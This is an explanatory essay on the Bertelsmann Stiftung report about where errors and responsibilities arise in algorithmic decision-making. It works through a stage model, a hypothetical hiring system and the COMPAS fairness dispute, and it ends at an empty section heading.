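# The Bertelsmann Stiftung report "Wo Maschinen irren können" on errors in algorithmic decisions

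## What the report is and why it was written

"Wo Maschinen irren können" ("Where machines can err") is a 2018 German working paper about software that judges people, for instance when a bank decides on a loan or a court on early release. Katharina Zweig, Sarah Fischer and Konrad Lischka wrote it for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation in Gütersloh. Its central claim is that unfair or wrong results can arise at many points before and after programmers write the code. The people who choose the data, decide what the software should measure, buy it, read its output or act on it can all introduce mistakes, so responsibility does not rest with programmers alone.

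The public, by contrast, often holds only the developers responsible, as Rohde (2018) observed in *Gütekriterien für algorithmische Prozesse*, a later paper from the same foundation. Rohde called this a simplification and pointed to Zweig's work: clients, politicians and institutions plan, commission and use these systems, and in doing so they also affect how much freedom the programmers have. Rohde conceded that involving so many kinds of people makes it hard to pick out one profession and confront it with clear demands.

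This account of the report is second-hand, based on Zweig's talks, companion papers and works that cite the report.

### Algorithms, ADM systems and learning components

Zweig explained algorithms using car navigation at the foundation in 2016 and again in a talk in April 2018. The input is a start, a destination and a road map with distances and traffic jams, and the output is the best route. An algorithm is the fixed series of steps that leads from input to output. For what Zweig (2018) calls a classical algorithm, people know exactly what goes in and what properties the solution must have. It also comes with a guarantee of quality, for example that the route is the best possible or at most three times worse than the best.

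Vieth and Wagner (2017), in *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet*, compare an algorithm to a baking recipe, except that a computer can't use "a pinch of salt" and needs an exact amount, such as two grams. They also use the example of a route planner. Before the software can compute a route, someone has to decide whether the user is driving or walking, and whether "best" means the shortest distance, the least time or the lowest tolls. A program that correctly finds the shortest route is still no use to a driver who wanted the fastest, and inspecting the code would not reveal the problem.

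A car insurer that wants to set a driver's premium according to risk can use an algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system. This is software that, together with its data, scores or classifies people or cases, either to make a decision itself or to help a person make one. In her Tübingen talk *Entseelte Entscheidungen*, Zweig (2018) divided such systems into those that give each person a score and those that sort people into classes. Her examples were car insurance and the Schufa, Germany's best-known credit bureau. Vieth and Wagner use the term "algorithmic decision-making" more broadly, for the whole process from collecting the data to interpreting the result and basing a decision on it.

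Anyone can measure a route afterwards and compare it with the alternatives, but a driver's riskiness can't be measured so directly. Somebody must first decide what counts as risky driving and which measurements will stand for it, and a different choice would give the same driver a different premium. Vieth and Wagner cite the manuscript of Zweig's report for the general point that concepts such as friendship or the relevance of a news item often have to be made measurable before an algorithm can work with them.

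The insurer's software can turn driving data into a score in two ways. Staff could write the rules themselves, such as one that adds ten points for every episode of hard braking. The result would still be an ADM system, since Zweig's Algorithm Accountability Lab expressly includes expert systems with man-made rules. Alternatively, the ADM system can have a learning component, which derives the decision rules from past data. This component goes through the records of earlier customers, including which of them later had accidents, and finds which habits went together with claims.

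The lab describes this as two separate pieces of source code. The first computes a statistical model from the old data, and the second applies that model to a new person and produces a score, a class or a place in a ranking. Vieth and Wagner warn in their account of data mining that the patterns the first piece finds are mostly correlations. Driving late at night might correlate with accidents in the records without causing them. A careful nurse who drives home from a late shift would then be rated a higher risk, even though both pieces of code ran as written.

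### Authors, title and date

The full title is *Wo Maschinen irren können. Fehlerquellen und Verantwortlichkeiten in Prozessen algorithmischer Entscheidungsfindung*. The subtitle means "Sources of error and responsibilities in processes of algorithmic decision-making". The report is no. 4 in the foundation's series "Impulse Algorithmenethik" (roughly, "Prompts on the ethics of algorithms").

Vieth and Wagner cited page 15 of the report in June 2017 and listed it as forthcoming under a narrower title, "Wo maschinelle Prognosen irren können" ("Where machine forecasts can err"). It came out in 2018 and was online by 30 May. It probably appeared early in the year, because the foundation numbers its digital publications through the year, and this one is number 6 for 2018, while a survey from May is number 22.

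Companion papers nos. 1, 2 and 8 carry a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 3.0 DE). Anyone may copy and share them with proper credit, but must release any changed version on the same terms. No. 4 very likely has the same licence, since the series had a policy of open publication.

Zweig is the computer scientist among the three authors. At the time she headed the Algorithm Accountability Lab at the technical university in Kaiserslautern. According to her speech to graduates, *Dringend gesucht* (Zweig 2018), she also coordinated the university's degree programme in "socioinformatics", which treats software and its social surroundings as one subject. Fischer and Lischka worked for the foundation. Fischer co-wrote no. 7 in the series, *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* (Fischer and Petersen 2018), a representative survey of what Germans know and think about algorithms. Lischka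 was a project manager in the foundation's digitalisation task force. He was one of the two people responsible for the first two papers in the series, and he co-wrote nos. 1, 3 and 6.

Sources differ on whom they credit for the report. The foundation's own list, as Rohde prints it, names only Zweig. A handout from the Algorithm Accountability Lab and the slides of a talk by Zweig (2019) also name the two foundation employees. Most likely, Zweig supplied the analysis and the two employees worked on the text with her, but that is a guess based on the credits.

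### Why the foundation took up the subject

Zweig had been talking to the foundation for well over a year before the report appeared. In June 2016 she spoke to a discussion circle there about personalisation, meaning services that adapt to each person's data. One example in Zweig (2016), in *Virtuelle öffentliche Räume*, was a schoolgirl whom cameras and sensors observe in class. The data could bring her individual feedback and the right support, but it could also produce a statement of the form "children with this trait fail to reach the Abitur in so many per cent of cases" (the Abitur is the school-leaving exam that qualifies pupils for university). The girl would then have a forecast attached to her based on what other children did.

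She returned in November for a lunch talk, *Algorithmen und Teilhabe* (Zweig, 2016), in which she asked when algorithms, big data and artificial intelligence endanger democracy, and where they make participation possible or prevent it. The second question was the foundation's own theme. Vieth and Wagner define *Teilhabe*, usually translated as "participation", as people and organisations having an equal part in political decisions and a fair share in social, cultural and economic life. In mid-2017 the foundation said it was exploring participation "in times of algorithms and big data". By July 2018 this work had become a project called "Ethik der Algorithmen" ("Ethics of Algorithms"), on the social effects of ADM systems.

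The series opened in May 2017 with *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* (Lischka and Klingel 2017), a collection of nine international cases. Its preface explains why the foundation acted. In Britain and the United States, automated procedures made the first assessment of up to 70 per cent of job applicants, according to a 2014 newspaper article. Judges in nine US states received software forecasts in criminal cases. The FBI was comparing pictures of offenders with 411 million images from driving licences, passports and visas.

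Germany was well behind other countries in using these systems. Its courts used no such forecasts, only 60 of its 1,000 largest companies had used computer-based selection of applicants in 2016, and automated face recognition was part of border control at seven airports. Lischka and Klingel saw this lag as an opportunity, because Germans could study other countries' mistakes before deciding how to use the systems and, in some areas, whether to use them at all.

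Lischka and Klingel also saw benefits in the technology. They report that software could estimate the spread of poverty in developing countries from satellite photographs almost as well as far more expensive surveys on the ground. Zweig devoted slides in her talks of early 2018 to human failings. One cites a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, which found that judges ruling on early release from prison were less willing to take risks the longer it had been since their last break. According to the slide, many such studies seem to prove that human beings are irrational and full of prejudice. It is fair to ask whether computers could do better, and the people who sell ADM systems would obviously say yes. A list of the ways in which a computer's judgement can go wrong helps people assess that answer before they accept it.

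### What the first two papers left open

Lischka and Klingel use each of their nine cases to illustrate one typical defect, though they admit that several defects tend to occur together in practice. In the case on forecasts about individual offenders, they worry that an institution may use a system quite differently from how its developers intended. In the case on predicting lead poisoning among children in Chicago, they worry that a more efficient procedure can distract people from asking whether the remedy as a whole is adequate. American credit scores are used to price insurance, a purpose for which Lischka and Klingel consider them unsuitable. In other cases, a social concept is hard to measure, or a method is so secret that outsiders cannot check it.

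None of the nine defects is a programming bug. This fits Zweig's claim very well, but it is weaker support than it may seem, because Lischka and Klingel chose their cases to illustrate different lessons. Nine examples picked that way cannot show how often coding errors cause the harm.

Vieth and Wagner's paper followed a month later and dealt with a different problem, how to decide which systems deserve the closest attention. It begins with two examples, a program that sets drivers' insurance premiums based on how they drive and one that predicts burglaries street by street so that the police can plan their patrols. People will disagree about which is more threatening, and some will reject both. To get beyond such reactions, Vieth and Wagner drew up a short questionnaire with seven criteria in three groups. The first group covers the economic and political power of the supplier or operator,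 the second how the system is embedded in society, and the third its consequences for basic political and social rights. The higher a system scores, the stricter the requirements it should meet. The police software scores higher than the car insurance program.

The questionnaire measures how much is at stake and deliberately does not assess the quality of the system, so a badly built system may well get the same score as a well-built one. Vieth and Wagner discuss quality only in a short passage, but it leads directly to the subject of the report. They write that participation usually depends less on the mathematical construction of the algorithm than on how people turn concepts into measurements, which questions they want answered, whether the algorithm they implement suits the task, and what data they collect. People also interpret the results and decide what follows from them.

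By the summer of 2017, the foundation had examples of what had gone wrong or might go wrong, and a way of ranking systems by their possible effect. It still lacked an ordered account of where each kind of error enters during a system's development and use, and who was responsible for preventing it. The preface to Vieth and Wagner's paper announced a further study on sources of error, which became "Wo Maschinen irren können", no. 4 in the series. The report provides this account through a model that follows an ADM system stage by stage from design to use.

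The report was written for non-specialists. The foundation published these working papers to start a debate in Germany, offered the first of them as material for workshops and asked for corrections and criticism. Zweig also wants the public involved in questions that expertise in computer science alone cannot settle. In her slides of January 2019, she writes that society has to help decide what counts as relevant news and has to judge whether a dataset is a suitable basis for answering a social question.

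The foundation describes no. 4 simply as a paper on sources of error and responsibilities. The series presents its data elsewhere, with the cases in no. 1 and the opinion survey in no. 7, while no. 5 is a legal opinion on the European data protection rules. So no. 4 is best read as conceptual analysis. Such analysis can show that an error is possible at a given point and who could prevent it. Measuring how often the error happens and how much harm it does requires studies of systems in actual use.

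## The stages of an algorithmic decision and the errors possible at each

Zweig's diagram of the path from an algorithm to a decision, shown in a Tübingen talk in early 2018, has seven steps: developing an algorithm, implementing it, collecting data, selecting data, choosing a method, interpreting the result and acting on it. *On Chances and Risks of Security Related Algorithmic Decision Making Systems* (Zweig, Wenzelburger and Krafft, 2018), from the same month, lists eight. It combines interpretation and action into one phase, "embedding", and adds a training phase and an optional feedback phase. The Bertelsmann report may divide the process slightly differently, but the article explains each phase and is a good guide to the model.

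The eight phases describe how people were building ADM systems at the time, including typical mistakes. Zweig and colleagues compiled the phases from conversations with designers and from written documentation of parts of the process. They did not intend them as an ideal.

A hypothetical firm receives several hundred applications for five vacancies and wants software to rank them. It has a good reason not to rely only on its recruiters, who may be biased. In a talk to works councillors from the car industry in June 2018, Zweig cited a field experiment by Kaas and Manger in which CVs with German-sounding names brought 14 per cent more invitations to interview than CVs with Turkish-sounding ones. The firm's system would go through the same stages as a real one.

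### From the general method to the firm's own data

In the first stage, algorithm development, researchers devise general methods for finding rules and correlations in data. This took place long before the firm had its idea. Many of the methods date from the past 20 years or so, and some, such as linear regression, which adds up weighted factors, are much older. Discrimination is hard to locate at this stage because the inventors had no particular applicants in mind. But every method rests on assumptions, and someone who uses it decades later may not know them.

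Next, programmers turn the published method into code and release it in a software package. They may be doctoral students or professionals, and are seldom the people who devised the method. Ordinary programming bugs arise at this stage. For example, if the code read a missing entry for work experience as zero years, applicants whose foreign employers don't fit the form would drop down the list. Zweig and colleagues call implementation errors perhaps the simplest kind of problem, but very difficult to detect in proprietary software, because outsiders can't see which subroutines it uses and have no specification for them.

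At the third stage, a data scientist chooses one of dozens of available algorithms. An algorithm can be coded correctly and still be unsuitable for the task. Zweig and colleagues give an example from criminal justice, where drug addicts and other offenders may have quite different profiles. A classical logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted factors into a probability, can't separate the two groups unless someone adds the distinction by hand.

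The same thing can happen in hiring. A two-year gap in a CV may mean one thing for a mother who stayed at home with a child and another for a man who kept losing jobs. If the formula gives all gaps the same weight, and that weight was calculated mostly from men's careers, it will misjudge the mother. A data scientist who has never talked to anyone in personnel may not know to distinguish these cases, which is why Zweig and colleagues want people from several disciplines on the team.

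The fourth stage is data collection. The firm plays a large part in it, because the institution that wants a system often owns the data. The firm's personnel files cover only the people it hired, and it knows nothing about other applicants beyond their applications. If its recruiters used to invite fewer people with Turkish names to interviews, the files will contain few records of such people's careers.

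What the software learns from this depends on what the firm has it predict. If the target is "was invited to interview", the software will copy the recruiters' preference. If the target is success in the job, the effect is harder to foresee. A handful of careers is too few to support a reliable rule, but if recruiters held these applicants to a higher standard, the few they hired may have done better than their colleagues. A history of biased hiring is therefore a good reason to examine the data, but it isn't enough to predict the direction of the error.

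In her Tübingen slides, Zweig names "entity recognition" as the most frequent problem with data. She presumably means working out which record belongs to which person. If the firm has employed two women called Anna Müller, one woman's warnings may end up in the other's file.

The fifth stage, data selection, is necessary only when the data were not collected for this purpose. The data scientist decides which fields are meaningful. Removing names and nationalities may not prevent discrimination, because a postcode or a mother tongue can indicate origin. Zweig's list of typical inputs for forecasts of reoffending leaves out ethnicity but includes the offender's financial situation and criminal relatives. Removing the sensitive field also makes it harder for the firm to check whether its system treats the groups differently.

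### Who counts as a good employee

Operationalisation means replacing an idea, such as "good employee", with something a computer can measure. Personnel files don't record whether someone is a good employee, so a firm could use length of service, sales figures, promotions or managers' marks in annual appraisals.

Each way of defining a successful employee favours different people. Length of service counts against someone who left because of a bullying manager. Sales depend partly on the district an employee was given. Appraisals contain the opinions of the managers who wrote them, so a system trained on them learns to predict whom the managers will like. If the managers are prejudiced, this definition of success makes the system discriminate, even when the applicants' own data are accurate and complete.

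The inputs must also be turned into something measurable. "Reliable", for example, might become "has had few employers". Zweig and colleagues say this is difficult because an algorithm can only work on digital data. The resulting measures can look odd. The questionnaire for COMPAS, an American tool for forecasting reoffending, includes a question about how often people get bored.

A bad operationalisation is especially hard to notice later, because the data scientist tests the finished system by comparing its scores with the chosen target. If the target is length of service, a system that predicts it well will pass, even if length of service is a poor sign of a good employee. A programming bug, by contrast, will often make the predictions visibly worse. This is a reason to check the definition more carefully than the code, but it is not evidence of how often firms get either wrong.

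### Training the system and measuring its quality

In the sixth stage the computer tries out different weights, compares the resulting scores with the known careers and keeps the weights that fit best. Separate software measures the quality of the trained model. The data scientist looks at the result, adjusts the settings and tries again. Zweig and colleagues point out that the quality measure doesn't depend on the learning method, so someone has to choose it separately.

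One common measure takes every possible pair of one good and one poor employee and counts how often the software ranks the good one higher. But the firm has five vacancies and cares mainly about the top of the list, and a system could score well on this measure by ordering the middle and bottom very well while ranking the first ten places badly. Zweig raises the same objection for criminal courts, which want to identify the highest-risk defendants among many rather than choose between two.

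If the firm also wants a fairness measure, for instance to compare how the system treats men and women, it has to choose which one. Zweig and Krafft's *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen* discusses two that are both logical and are each justified in some fields of use, but that a system can't satisfy at the same time. A data scientist who uses the one that comes with the software package decides a question of principle for the firm, perhaps without noticing.

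If the quality is too low, the team may change the data, which can also change, unnoticed, what the system predicts. When the American intelligence programme SKYNET had too few known terrorist couriers to learn from, its designers added people who were only suspects. A firm with few outstanding employees on file could likewise add those whom managers considered promising. The measured quality might rise, but the software would then predict whom managers consider promising rather than who will be outstanding.

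Some errors will remain even if everyone works carefully. As Zweig and colleagues stress, no set of properties makes a person a criminal, and in almost all cases no rules exist that would sort people perfectly. The same surely holds for good employees. An applicant can therefore be wrongly rejected without anyone in the chain having made a mistake.

### What the recruiter does with the score

The seventh stage, embedding, begins when the firm installs the system and trains its staff to enter data and interpret the results. At this stage the firm may put the system to a new use, such as deciding whom to hire with a score designed to show which new employees need extra training. COMPAS was similarly first used for decisions after trial, such as places in drug therapy, and later for decisions before trial.

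A score of "40 per cent" on a job application means that of 100 earlier employees with the same recorded characteristics, 40 did well. A recruiter will probably read it as a statement about the applicant herself. In her slides on reoffending, Zweig mocks this misreading by saying that if the offender were a cat with seven lives, he would reoffend in three of them. She calls judging people by such a figure "algorithmische Sippenhaftung", after the punishment of whole families for one member's offence, and says that people who act on it are following a prejudice legitimised by an algorithm. The way the figure is displayed also matters, because a red light would give the recruiter less information than the number but would probably influence her more.

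*Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner 2022) cites page 15 of the report for the expectation that people will decide faster with software that makes suggestions than without it. The same people must also examine those suggestions critically, often with too little training and without knowing exactly how the software works. These demands conflict. If a firm doubles the number of applications per recruiter because the software "helps", each recruiter has half as much time per application to find the software's mistakes. Zweig's slides list decision-makers' limited attention first among the errors of use.

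Automation bias is psychologists' term for failing to check or question a system's bad suggestions. Adensamer and colleagues attribute it to a habit of saving mental effort that people have regardless of intelligence or education. Lischka and Klingel add that people may regard a software forecast as more objective and meaningful than other information, and then stop questioning it.

The research that Adensamer and colleagues review is mixed, though. Some employees work around the software whenever they can. Others accept its suggestions unchecked because they feel they have little say anyway. In other documented cases, staff noticed unsuitable suggestions and used their own judgement. Blind obedience is therefore a real danger but not inevitable, and much depends on the working conditions the firm creates.

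One of those conditions is the set of rules people work under. Zweig lists two further problems of use, that "best practice" requires people to use the software and that they delegate responsibility to it. The two reinforce each other. When consulting the score is the professional standard, a recruiter who overrides a correct recommendation is blamed more than one who follows a false recommendation, even where the harm is the same, because the second did what the firm expected and can blame the software.

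The imbalance is even stronger in hiring. Everyone can see the mistake when a recruiter hires someone despite a low score and that person fails, but nobody finds out when she follows the score and rejects an excellent candidate. Agreeing with the software is therefore the safe choice for her, even when she has good reasons to doubt it. A firm that leaves the final decision to a human may get much less protection from the software's errors than it expects.

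Automation also changes how many people are affected. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail bias", the discrimination in individual human decisions, from "wholesale bias", which reaches everyone whom an automated system assesses. A prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants she assesses. Zweig and colleagues grant that ADM systems are objective in one narrow sense, since they judge people with the same properties in the same way at any time of day. But if the rule is unfair, applying it consistently means treating every applicant it covers unfairly.

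### Why a rejected applicant cannot refute the score

In the optional eighth stage, somebody compares the predictions with what people actually did and feeds the result back into the system. A search engine gets this feedback whenever a user clicks on a link or ignores it. A firm that uses an algorithm to screen job applicants gets feedback only on the people it hires. It will notice within months if a high scorer does badly (a false positive), but it doesn't find out when it has rejected someone who would have done well (a false negative).

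A rejected applicant can't prove her score wrong, because the proof would have to come from the job she didn't get. She may do well elsewhere, but that is a different job, and the firm is unlikely to hear of it. Even if she had been hired and had done well, her success would not contradict a forecast that 40 in 100 such people do well. Zweig compares her to an offender who has been sent to prison and can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

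Zweig and colleagues call this "asymmetric feedback", a point they take from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. It also makes the system worse at learning. If the software wrongly rejects everyone with a gap in their CV, the next round of personnel data will contain nobody with a gap, so nothing in it will correct the rule. According to Zweig and colleagues, people often stop feeding current data to such systems to avoid this narrowing, and so give up one of the main strengths of machine learning.

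The firm could test its rule by hiring some low scorers at random and tracking how they perform. This would cost money, and managers would have to accept some predictable failures. The results would show how often the system is wrong about people like the rejected applicant, but she still wouldn't have the job.

### Where the chain begins and ends

The Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the German trade unions, published another model five years later. *Automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme* (Mollen and Hondrich 2023) deals with "people analytics", software that evaluates people at work. Its machine-learning pipeline has five steps, which start with defining the problem and end with use and then retraining.

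Zweig's eight phases contain no step for defining the problem. They start with researchers and programmers who have no connection to the firm, which is useful for tracing a fault to its origin. But someone who used the list to check the hiring system would consider what "good employee" means only when looking at the data. By then the firm has already decided that software can solve its problem, though it may just have needed more recruiters.

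Zweig addresses the question in another diagram from the Tübingen talk. It starts with the observation that human decisions are not good or cheap enough, then moves to the choice of data-based decisions and then to the choice of a learning system. Beside these steps she asks what the social or economic goal is, what exactly the system optimises and who decides this. The five-step pipeline has the practical advantage of putting such questions at the start, when a works council can still object to the whole project.

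The two models also differ at the end of the process, in how they treat learning from new data. Mollen and Hondrich make retraining a regular step. Zweig and colleagues call feedback optional because it seemed to them that not all operators re-evaluate their systems automatically or even regularly. Their description is more accurate if firms behave that way, but including a fixed step can help people remember that a system trained on the careers of 2010 may not suit the applicants of 2023. Retraining does not correct one-sided feedback, however, and a firm that retrains on its own hires may make its old errors more permanent.

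The firm can't use either sequence to decide where to spend its money first, because Zweig's model gives no frequencies and her remark about entity recognition comes without figures. Talking to designers is a reasonable way to learn what they do, but a poor way to count mistakes they haven't noticed. The model also can't show whether the software improves on the recruiters. Adensamer and colleagues cite a 1999 study that found "strikingly few" investigations of whether decision support reduces errors, and that left open the possibility that new errors from the software partly replace the human ones.

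### Shared responsibility or nobody's responsibility

Zweig titles the stage diagram "Verkettete Verantwortlichkeiten" (chained responsibilities). The chain includes the researcher, the data scientist and the institution that acts on the result. A reasonable concern is that, with so many people involved, each can blame the next.

Zweig and colleagues acknowledge that the many actors and steps make it difficult to hold individual decision-makers accountable. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which a group is responsible together but nobody can say how much responsibility falls on any one member. Zweig responds by dividing the process into steps and asking who decides what at each one. The report's subtitle, which pairs sources of error with responsibilities, suggests the same approach. On this view, the number of people involved dilutes responsibility only as long as nobody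 has written down their tasks.

Julia Gundlach, a project manager in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's algorithm ethics project, later compared the situation to an orchestra, telling ERGO (2021) that every musician shares responsibility for the sound and nobody can blame the instruments. The comparison counters the excuse that "the computer decided", but it is less helpful for identifying who made an error, because an orchestra has a conductor who can hear a wrong note and the hiring system may have nobody in that role. Initiative D21, a German network on digital society, argues that imposing sanctions for broken standards requires a clear allocation of responsibilities, which a general sense of joint responsibility doesn't provide.

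Adensamer and colleagues name the report among works that discuss responsibility, but say that most such works don't look closely at the difficulties that shared powers create in large, hierarchical organisations. The criticism fits Zweig's diagram, which treats "institutions" and "firms" as single actors. In the imaginary firm, the board bought the software, the head of personnel set the number of applications per hour, and the recruiter clicked "reject". They have very different amounts of power, and the recruiter probably has the least.

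Adensamer and colleagues therefore propose that nobody's responsibility should exceed their practical power to decide. If the recruiter must use the score, can't override it and can't get the system changed, she can't be held ultimately responsible for the result. They also want organisations to settle these questions before introducing a system. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* (2020), a guide for public authorities, takes a similar approach, describing eleven separate roles in planning, developing and using such systems.

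The limit makes the stage model much more useful. The data scientist is responsible for a method that doesn't suit the problem, and the managers are responsible for a foolish definition of a good employee or an impossible workload. Even a carefully built system will wrongly reject some applicants, because no rule sorts people perfectly. Nobody at any single stage made a mistake in those cases, but someone at the firm knew, or should have known, that they would occur and chose to use the system anyway.

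## What real cases and calculations show about these errors

Later works cite the report for general points, such as the need to make social concepts measurable, and not for particular systems, so they don't show which real systems it discusses. Zweig's talks are a better guide to the examples she had in mind. In *Funktionsweise und Fehlerquellen bei selbstlernenden Algorithmen*, a talk on how such software works and goes wrong, Zweig (2017) used forecasts of reoffending as her example. COMPAS, the best-known American tool for such forecasts, is also the main case in her 2018 chapter with Tobias Krafft, which the Algorithm Accountability Lab lists next to the report as further reading. The report probably discusses COMPAS too, but that is an inference. Few ADM systems have had their errors counted so publicly, so the case is worth following in detail either way.

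### COMPAS and the two offenders

Zweig (2018) described two offenders, Brisha and Vernon, in *HAL übernehmen Sie!*, a talk given in Stuttgart in May to a working group on technology and the courts, and asked which would reoffend. Brisha had four juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon had committed two armed robberies and attempted another. COMPAS put Brisha in risk class 8 out of 10 and Vernon in class 3, but Vernon was the one who later committed a serious theft.

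The pair comes from *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom. Brisha is black and Vernon is white. On its own, the example is weak evidence of racial bias. If 60 per cent of the people in class 8 reoffend, 40 per cent do not, so anyone who reads enough files will find a case like Brisha's. They could probably also find a pair with the races reversed.

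ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The developer groups the ten risk classes into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). ProPublica counted medium and high together as "higher risk".

COMPAS overestimated the risk of reoffending more often for black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7 per cent of white defendants had a low score (a false negative), compared with 28.0 per cent of black defendants.

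*Genauigkeit von Algorithmen bei Vorhersage für Risiko von Rückfallkriminalität*, a Science Media Center briefing for journalists, misstates these percentages. It gives 44.9 and 23.5 per cent as the shares of people *in the high-risk group* who did not reoffend, which is a different quantity. If that were correct, a high score would be wrong about black defendants almost twice as often as about white ones, and the developer would have had no defence.

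### Why ProPublica and the developer could both be right

The developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong fairness measure. Zweig and Krafft explain that equivant wants each risk class to have the same reoffending rate for every group. If 60 per cent of all people in class 8 reoffend, the rate should be 60 per cent for both the black and the white people in that class. By this measure COMPAS is fair. Even in ProPublica's own data, about 63 per cent of black defendants with a higher-risk score reoffended, compared with about 59 per cent of white defendants with such a score.

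ProPublica measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had a bad score, while Equivant measured what share of the people with a bad score reoffended. These shares can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 offenders. In group A, 600 people reoffend, and in group B, 300 do. In each group, a score flags 70 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 75 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

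| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 300 |
| People who do not reoffend | 400 | 700 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 420 | 210 |
| All people flagged | 560 | 280 |
| False positives | 140 | 70 |
| False positives as a share of those who do not reoffend | 35% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, so equivant would be satisfied. But ProPublica would call the result unfair, because someone who will never commit another offence has a 35 per cent chance of being flagged in group A and a 10 per cent chance in group B.

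The gap comes from the base rates. If three out of four flagged people reoffend, every three correct flags bring one wrong one. Group A has twice as many reoffenders to catch, so it also gets twice as many false positives, and they fall on 400 harmless people instead of 700. As a formula:

false positive rate = (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × share of reoffenders caught × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags)

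For group A this is 600/400 × 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.35, and for group B it is 300/700 × 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.10. In Broward County, about 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. These base rates were closer than those of groups A and B, but they differed enough to cause the same problem.

Zweig and Krafft use a thought experiment to show that a more careful designer could not avoid this. Take a group C of 105 people and a group D of 135, with 45 reoffenders in each. The designer fills the high-risk class in batches of five reoffenders and one harmless person, so that the share of reoffenders in the class is the same for both groups, and stops once reoffenders make up only about 22 per cent of the people left over. Group C starts at 43 per cent and needs six batches, while group D starts at 33 per cent and needs four. Since every batch contains one harmless person,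 6 of the 60 harmless people in group C are wrongly classed as high-risk, compared with 4 of the 90 in group D.

This version is stricter than the example with 1,000 people because here people labelled low-risk also reoffend at the same rate in both groups. (In the earlier example, 41 per cent of the unflagged people in group A reoffend, against 12.5 per cent in group B.) But the software catches 30 of the 45 reoffenders in group C and only 20 of the 45 in group D. ProPublica found the same pattern, with more false positives in the group with the higher base rate and more missed reoffenders in the group with the lower base rate.

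Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that when base rates differ, no score can satisfy both demands unless its predictions are perfect. To equalize false positive rates with the same software, a court would in practice have to require a higher score before flagging someone from group A. Two people with the same score would then be treated differently because of their group, which many people would also call discrimination.

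ProPublica's figures therefore don't prove that anyone at Northpointe made a mistake, but Northpointe's reply doesn't remove the burden on harmless black defendants. Zweig and Krafft add that human experts face the same contradiction and must also decide which kind of fairness they want. This weakens another of their conclusions, that contradictory demands are a sign that a situation is unsuitable for an ADM system. A judge who replaces the software still faces two groups with different base rates, so the contradiction is not a reason to prefer the judge, though there may be other good reasons.

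### An arrest record is not a record of crime

ProPublica and equivant both relied on official records to decide who had reoffended, because nobody has a list of all crimes. An offence enters those records only if someone notices it and the police identify a suspect. For a conviction, a prosecutor must also bring a charge and a court must find the person guilty, and some of the people convicted are innocent. Each step depends partly on things other than what the person did, such as where the police patrol and whether the accused can afford a good lawyer.

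In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each have 300 who buy illegal drugs. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and catch 90 of the buyers. In the other they catch 30. The records show rates of 9 and 3 per cent for identical behaviour, and software trained on them will assign triple the risk to people in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood. If a data scientist tests the software against next year's arrests, made by the same patrols, its forecasts will look accurate.

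This is a failure of operationalisation, because the software predicts arrests when the court wants to know about crime. Leaving race out of the data does not fix the problem if the data still include the neighbourhood.

Zweig and Krafft don't address why reoffending rates differ between groups, because their arithmetic works the same way whatever the reason. But the reason matters a lot in the dispute over COMPAS. If part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent comes from heavier policing, some black defendants whose forecasts count as correct did nothing worse than white defendants who were not caught. Equivant's claim that a score means the same for everyone would then hold for arrests but not for crimes.

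The size of the distortion depends on the offence. Police hear of nearly every murder but very few drug purchases, so a forecast of serious violence probably rests on better data than a forecast of any new offence. The Broward County figures can't show how large the distortion is, because they consist of the records whose accuracy is in doubt.

### Software against untrained people

Forecasts can treat people equally and still be inaccurate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared the accuracy of COMPAS with that of people who had no training in criminal justice. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants read short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Their pooled answers were right in about 67 per cent of cases, and COMPAS was right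 in about 65 per cent. A simple formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well.

In 2020 Jerry Lin, Sharad Goel and colleagues could only partly repeat this result. As the Science Media Center reports, lay people again matched COMPAS when they had just five facts about each defendant. They did worse than software when they had more facts and got no feedback after each answer. Another tool the researchers tested, the LSI-R, also beat the lay people.

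The later conditions are closer to those in a court, where a judge reads a long file and may never learn what became of the defendant. Johannes Schmees and Stephan Dreyer of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, who commented for the Science Media Center, saw the results as an example of people's well-known tendency to concentrate on the details of the individual and give little or no weight to how common reoffending is in general.

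Both experiments, though, compared software with laypeople rather than trained judges. Tobias Matzner, a professor of media studies at Paderborn, thought this was a serious flaw. He remarked that few people outside AI research would think of testing how well laypeople can forecast crime. Still, the experiments show that a much simpler method can easily match a commercial tool, since Lin and colleagues also came close to the accuracy of COMPAS and the LSI-R with a plain regression model. A court that pays for a complicated score should at least ask what it gains from the extra complexity.

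Accuracy can also be a misleading measure. In groups where few people reoffended, COMPAS and the LSI-R were no more accurate than a rule that always predicts "will not reoffend". If 10 people in 100 reoffend, that rule is right 90 per cent of the time but identifies none of the reoffenders.

The label "high risk" can be just as misleading. In her Stuttgart talk, Zweig divided 90 offenders into three risk classes. In the lowest class, 2 of 37 people (5 per cent) reoffended, and in the highest, 10 of 24 (42 per cent). The score clearly contains information, but most people in the highest class did not reoffend.

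### Searching for a few people among a million

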